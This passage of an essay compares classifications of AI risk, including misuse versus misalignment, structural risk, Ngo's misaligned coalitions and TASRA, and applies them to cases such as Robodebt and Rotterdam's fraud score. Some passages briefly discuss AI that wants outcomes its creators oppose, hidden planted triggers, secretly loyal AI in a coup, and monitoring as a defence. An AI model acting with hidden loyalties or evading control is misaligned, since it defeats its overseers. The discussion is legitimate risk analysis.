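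Gradual disempowerment would be harder to detect, because it might never produce an event that anyone could challenge in court. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These could all rise in a country that was simply getting richer. A more direct test would be whether governments still change policy when most voters want them to, even when they would lose money or power by doing so.

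## Repairing or replacing the two categories

Gradual disempowerment is neither misuse nor misalignment on either reading, because nobody intends it and no system has to go wrong. Since at least 2019, researchers have criticised the usual categories for missing harms of this kind, though most were concerned with war or human extinction rather than welfare offices. Some wanted to add a category, and others wanted to drop the distinction altogether. People who found the distinction useful responded to these criticisms in detail.

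### From accidents to misalignment

In 2019 the usual division was between misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accidents as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding its surroundings. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) lists three kinds of disaster. In misuse, the people involved want the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wants it and its creators don't. In an accident, an error causes an outcome that nobody in power wants. In October 2024, Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, told an audience that the speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all accepted misuse and misalignment.

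The term "accident" clearly covered ordinary error, but "misalignment" doesn't if it means that the AI wanted the outcome. MiDAS, Michigan's error-prone fraud detector, had no wants, so its errors would not count as misalignment in that sense. DeepMind's scheme restores a category for such errors, which it calls "mistakes", but its safety plan leaves that category out. These documents can't establish how the whole field's vocabulary changed.

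Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an overcautious car would look bad beside its competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

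Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect how people use it. On one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a much larger war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's suggested remedies include shared rules and institutions, because no party can remove such pressures alone.

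They don't extend this to every harm. For example, they say a single company or country can reasonably tackle accidental algorithmic bias by itself. By that standard, Rotterdam needed to fix or abandon its fraud score, not negotiate with other cities.

### Bob's business, and the question of blame

Grace argues that it often makes little sense to ask whose values produced an outcome. In her example, Bob buys an AI system that plans business strategy and will save his company, though he suspects that if such purchases continue, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses thriving.

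This sounds like misuse, because Bob knowingly chose it. It is also misalignment, because the strange values that prevailed were the AI's. The outcome required both his choice and those values. It may also have been an accident on the part of legislators or the system's makers, who left the choice to Bob.

A fraud score that officials keep using despite known defects is a more realistic case. But the score and the officials' use of it still need separate fixes, since engineers can look for a better score while a court orders officials to stop using the old one. Grace's argument is a good reason not to insist on one label per case, but a weaker reason to abandon the labels.

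Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, focuses more on blame. ("X-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence or long-term future.) Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because most people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the large majority of the risk is structural, like climate change.

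The description fits Robodebt well. It was no accident that the scheme ran for two and a half years after it was clear that it was unlawful, but this could have happened without anyone wanting false debts. Krueger might not welcome the example, because he says in the discussion below the post that the focus should be squarely on human extinction. He thinks lesser abuses too easily become political and make it harder for people to coordinate.

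### The replies to Krueger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, denied that the word "accident" excuses anyone. In his example, a driver who closes their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes has had an accident and is to blame for it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" instead suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but feared that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful.

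Shah's reply matters a great deal for harm by states. In the Robodebt scheme, investigators found that two officials had deliberately misled others. A purely structural account would make that finding easy to overlook, and a minister would rather hear that incentives caused such a scheme.

Byrnes also thought the distinction was useful for teaching. An AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Newcomers tend to assume researchers are worried about the second possibility, because the first sounds like science fiction, so researchers need a way to separate the two. Rob Bensinger called the underlying concepts very natural, since the developers either intended the terrible outcome or didn't. If a would-be dictator builds an AI that won't obey, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the dictator's wishes had no effect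 on it.

Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers had sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. Much of the disagreement about Robodebt depends on this distinction. Officials could predict that averaging would produce false debts, whether or not they wanted them.

Byrnes eventually agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide existential risks from AI. Suppose two countries at war each tell an AI to win, and the fighting kills everyone. Both AIs did what their generals asked, but Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side a misuser. Byrnes kept a different distinction, between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and one doing something they never wanted, and regarded the unclear cases as marginal. Krueger replied that intentions are better thought of as incomplete specifications. Unclear cases may be marginal in cases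 of human extinction, but they are common in public administration, as with the invented council that never thought about disabled permits.

Another commenter, zeshen, defended the categories as a guide to remedies. In zeshen's analogy, film sets need better safety rules if an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for different laws and security, and wars call for better international relations. Shah and colleagues take a similar view in DeepMind's paper. If a harm belongs to two areas, they would generally use the defences for both. Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause to find places to intervene, though they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

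Overlap between misuse and misalignment is a weak objection to the two categories, just as a doctor doesn't need new names for two diseases when one patient has both. The categories have a more serious problem if they leave a harm with no remedy, or the wrong one.

### When every risk is structural

Krueger recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped write, as a primer, but the post warns against claims like Krueger's. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a type of risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural. A better question is how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would help. The post allows people to reserve the word "structural" for risks in which incentives are especially important, which may be what Krueger meant, but such a category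 has vague boundaries.

Incentives contributed to nearly every case described so far. ICE officers had an arrest target, DOGE's staff had a 30-day deadline, and officials in Xinjiang risked detention themselves if they seemed disloyal. If the presence of such incentives is enough to make a harm "structural", the word covers almost everything and doesn't help anyone choose a remedy.

DeepMind's definition is stricter, because it excludes harms that one party could have prevented. Even so, whether a harm counts as structural can depend on which person one considers. If the officer who stopped the white van in Woodburn had refused, a colleague with the same target could have stopped it instead. The arrests therefore look structural from the officer's position, but not from that of the manager who set the target.

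The post's author later had doubts too, and wrote in reply to a critic that sorting risks this way "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to be "mostly" responsible.

A comment on the same post suggests using degrees of fault from law instead. The examples here are only possible placements, and a court might disagree with them:

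| Degree of fault | What the person knew | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Mass detention in Xinjiang |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect | Robodebt from 2017 |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Arrests in Woodburn |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of harm | The arrest of Nick in Jacksonville |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | The reversed bias in Amsterdam's pilot |

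This scale handles people who accept harm without wanting it better than the broad reading of misuse does, because it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer about them. But it applies most naturally to individuals, and the people who ran Robodebt did not all know the same things. It is also little help in preventing the next case, since stopping a reckless agency might take the same court order as stopping a malicious one.

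### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo's talk, based on research done at OpenAI, proposes abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go off and do something by itself. From then on, it may act much like a misaligned AI that chose the same goal without being told. Ngo argues that the technical defences are also similar:

| Against misalignment | Against misuse |
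|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with it |
| Detect an AI that may suddenly abandon its good behaviour | Detect an AI in which someone has planted a hidden trigger |
| Stop one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave | Stop a person from doing the same |

DeepMind's own plan supports part of this argument, since it uses monitoring and access controls against both dangers.

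Ngo thinks the kind of actor matters more for governments than whether a human or an AI started the trouble. Restricting openly available AI models makes sense if terrorists are the main worry about biological weapons. But states have built most of the worst of these weapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not the public does, so open models might be worth having because they help defenders.

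Ngo therefore suggests looking for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. It usually wouldn't matter who was in charge. Small coalitions, such as terrorist groups, are a danger when AI is widely available, while large ones are a danger when only a few people control it. Ngo worries that American political parties will each focus on one of these dangers, and he wants a way of thinking that covers both. He says he has no clear classification of coalitions.

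The idea works well for a coup that relies on secretly loyal AI. Anyone who found a hidden loyalty in an army's systems would need to remove it, whether a company's chief executive or an earlier AI put it there. But treating the two dangers as one can hide the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. Training AI to obey its operators makes it harder for AI to take control of a coalition, but also makes it easier for a minister to run one.

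Ngo's definition doesn't fit Robodebt comfortably, and it is better to admit that the scheme lies outside it. The scheme was arguably illegitimate, but the government was trying to recover money, not to gain power. Even if the government claimed a power to collect debts that it didn't legally have, calling that a grab for power would make any unlawful parking fine one too. The definition would then no longer pick out the coups it was meant for.

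### Government as the main hazard

*Misalignment by design*, a two-part essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that AI is more dangerous in the hands of government than in itself. AI makes it much cheaper to collect information, watch people, classify them and predict what they will do. The essay warns that government will use AI to exercise its judgment on a larger scale, which will also scale up its frequent mistakes.

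This is close to what happened with Robodebt. The essay is also right that a government can control AI through guidance, subsidies and the terms of public contracts, as well as through regulation. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" is a good example of control through contract terms.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment by Design”* uses the quoted phrase for a deliberate fusion of government power, companies seeking favours, and social and economic management. This covers much more than enforcement, and the dangers it lists include larger unemployment benefits as well as surveillance. "Misalignment" here describes a political system in which an AI could be perfectly obedient.

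The Competitive Enterprise Institute's proposed remedies are private infrastructure, fewer subsidies, stronger property rights, legal liability and reliance on ordinary law. Ordinary law did help in several of the cases, including Robodebt and the humanities grants. Private power lines or data centres, however, seem unlikely to have stopped an agency from averaging people's incomes. Private ownership also does not keep technology away from the state, since companies such as Palantir and Flock sell it to enforcement agencies.

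### Three other classifications

Other researchers have designed schemes that don't start from misuse and misalignment. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society by who is accountable and what they expected. Their decision tree asks:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
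3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the result was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and otherwise criminal weaponisation.

Every harm has a place in the tree, but Critch and Russell warn that this alone doesn't make the tree useful. One could also sort every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. A classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

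Wilful indifference is a useful class for cases like Robodebt, because it covers officials who foresee harm and allow it in pursuit of something else. But the questions in the tree are about what a technology's creators expected, and a state often uses technology that somebody else created. OpenAI created ChatGPT, expected it to have a major impact, and plans for serious risks, but didn't intend harm. The tree would therefore classify the cancellation of the humanities grants as wilful indifference by OpenAI. If the same questions are about DOGE, whose staff deliberately cancelled the grants, the classification is state weaponisation, which is a rather strong term for cancelling grants but at least identifies who cancelled them.

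The tree also assumes that the creators share one set of expectations. The two Australian departments behind Robodebt apparently did not share the early legal advice against it, so some parts of the government knew of the advice and others did not.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races to build and deploy AI, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI that people cannot control. Their account of malicious use includes repression by governments, which they call "top-down" misuse. Unlike DeepMind's definition, their account doesn't require the developer to object, so it covers Xinjiang. They also note that a remedy for one harm can cause another. A government that fears terrorists might watch everyone and restrict AI to a trusted few, which could help it become a dictatorship.

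The scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues is less convincing on flawed scores. It puts the extreme pursuit of a bad proxy under rogue AI, which seems an odd label for Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. Their section on organisations fits Rotterdam better. It recommends audits, several layers of defence and a culture in which staff can raise concerns, and Rotterdam never ran the script it had for detecting bias. Robodebt belongs in that section too, although the word "accident" doesn't suit it.

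The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which it defines as risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Systemic risks include automation bias, listed under threats to human autonomy, so the scheme covers officials who trust a machine too much. But the report is limited to general-purpose AI, so it excludes Robodebt's formula and Rotterdam's fraud model. It is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which included bias and privacy. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks and is meant to complement other bodies' work on human rights and fairness, which is a sensible division of labour. Still, its three categories would leave out most of the cases here if treated as a complete list of the ways AI can harm people.

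### The cases side by side

The next table compares five ways of classifying the same cases. It applies Critch and Russell's classification to whoever used the system instead of whoever created it, and omits their requirement that the harm affect society as a whole. "Misuse*" marks cases that count as misuse only if knowingly accepting harm is enough.

| Case | What might have helped | Narrow split | Broad split | DeepMind's four areas | Critch and Russell | Ngo's coalitions |
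|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk follows a former partner | Block the clerk's access | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation | No |
| Rotterdam, defects unknown | Better data, or no score | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Worse than expected | No |
| Robodebt from 2017 | An enforceable order to stop | Neither | Misuse* | None | Wilful indifference | No |
| Woodburn arrests | An enforceable order to stop, and no arrest target | Neither | Misuse* | None | Wilful indifference | Doubtful |
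| Face match in Jacksonville | Independent evidence before the arrest | Neither | Misalignment, for the match only | Mistake | Worse than expected | No |
| Xinjiang platform | Courts and auditors the party doesn't control | Neither | Misuse | None | State weaponisation | Yes, if tightening existing control counts |
| Coup with secretly loyal AI | Tests for hidden loyalties | Depends on whose intent counts as the developer's | Both | Misuse, misalignment or both | Criminal weaponisation | Yes |
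| Gradual disempowerment | Agreements between states | Neither | Neither | Structural risk | Diffusion of responsibility | No |

The narrow split leaves five of the eight cases without a label, although those five need quite different remedies. The broad split labels more of the cases, but it groups Robodebt, Woodburn and Xinjiang with the clerk's case. Of those four, only the clerk's case involves someone who can be kept out of the system without stopping the agency.

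DeepMind's two extra areas cover the face match and gradual disempowerment. In the three remaining cases, a state intended the harm or arguably accepted it. Dropping the developer's wishes from the definition of misuse would bring in Xinjiang. It would also bring in the other two if accepting the harm were enough, but restricting access would still not help.

Ngo's concept of coalitions separates attempts to seize power from everything else. This helps identify which cases threaten a country's ability to correct its government, but it doesn't help decide whether to improve a fraud score or a police investigation.

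Critch and Russell's tree does best at separating cases that need different remedies, provided its questions are asked about the user. It groups Robodebt with Woodburn, which makes sense because both needed someone with the power to stop an agency that was accepting harm. It separates them from Rotterdam's case as it stood before the defects were known, when telling officials about the problem might have been enough. But it also groups the clerk with the plotters of a coup, and Rotterdam's score with an arrest that a more careful investigation would have prevented.

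Critch and Russell's remedies are also uneven. For wilful indifference they recommend outside audits, professional standards, regulation and AI that auditors can understand. Audits might have helped in Australia, but the formula was already easy to understand, and tribunal decisions had repeatedly explained what was wrong with it. For state weaponisation, they mention law enforcement in the decision tree but discuss only war. They suggest that AI could help countries negotiate treaties and share control of powerful systems, but this would not help people whom a government detains within its own borders.
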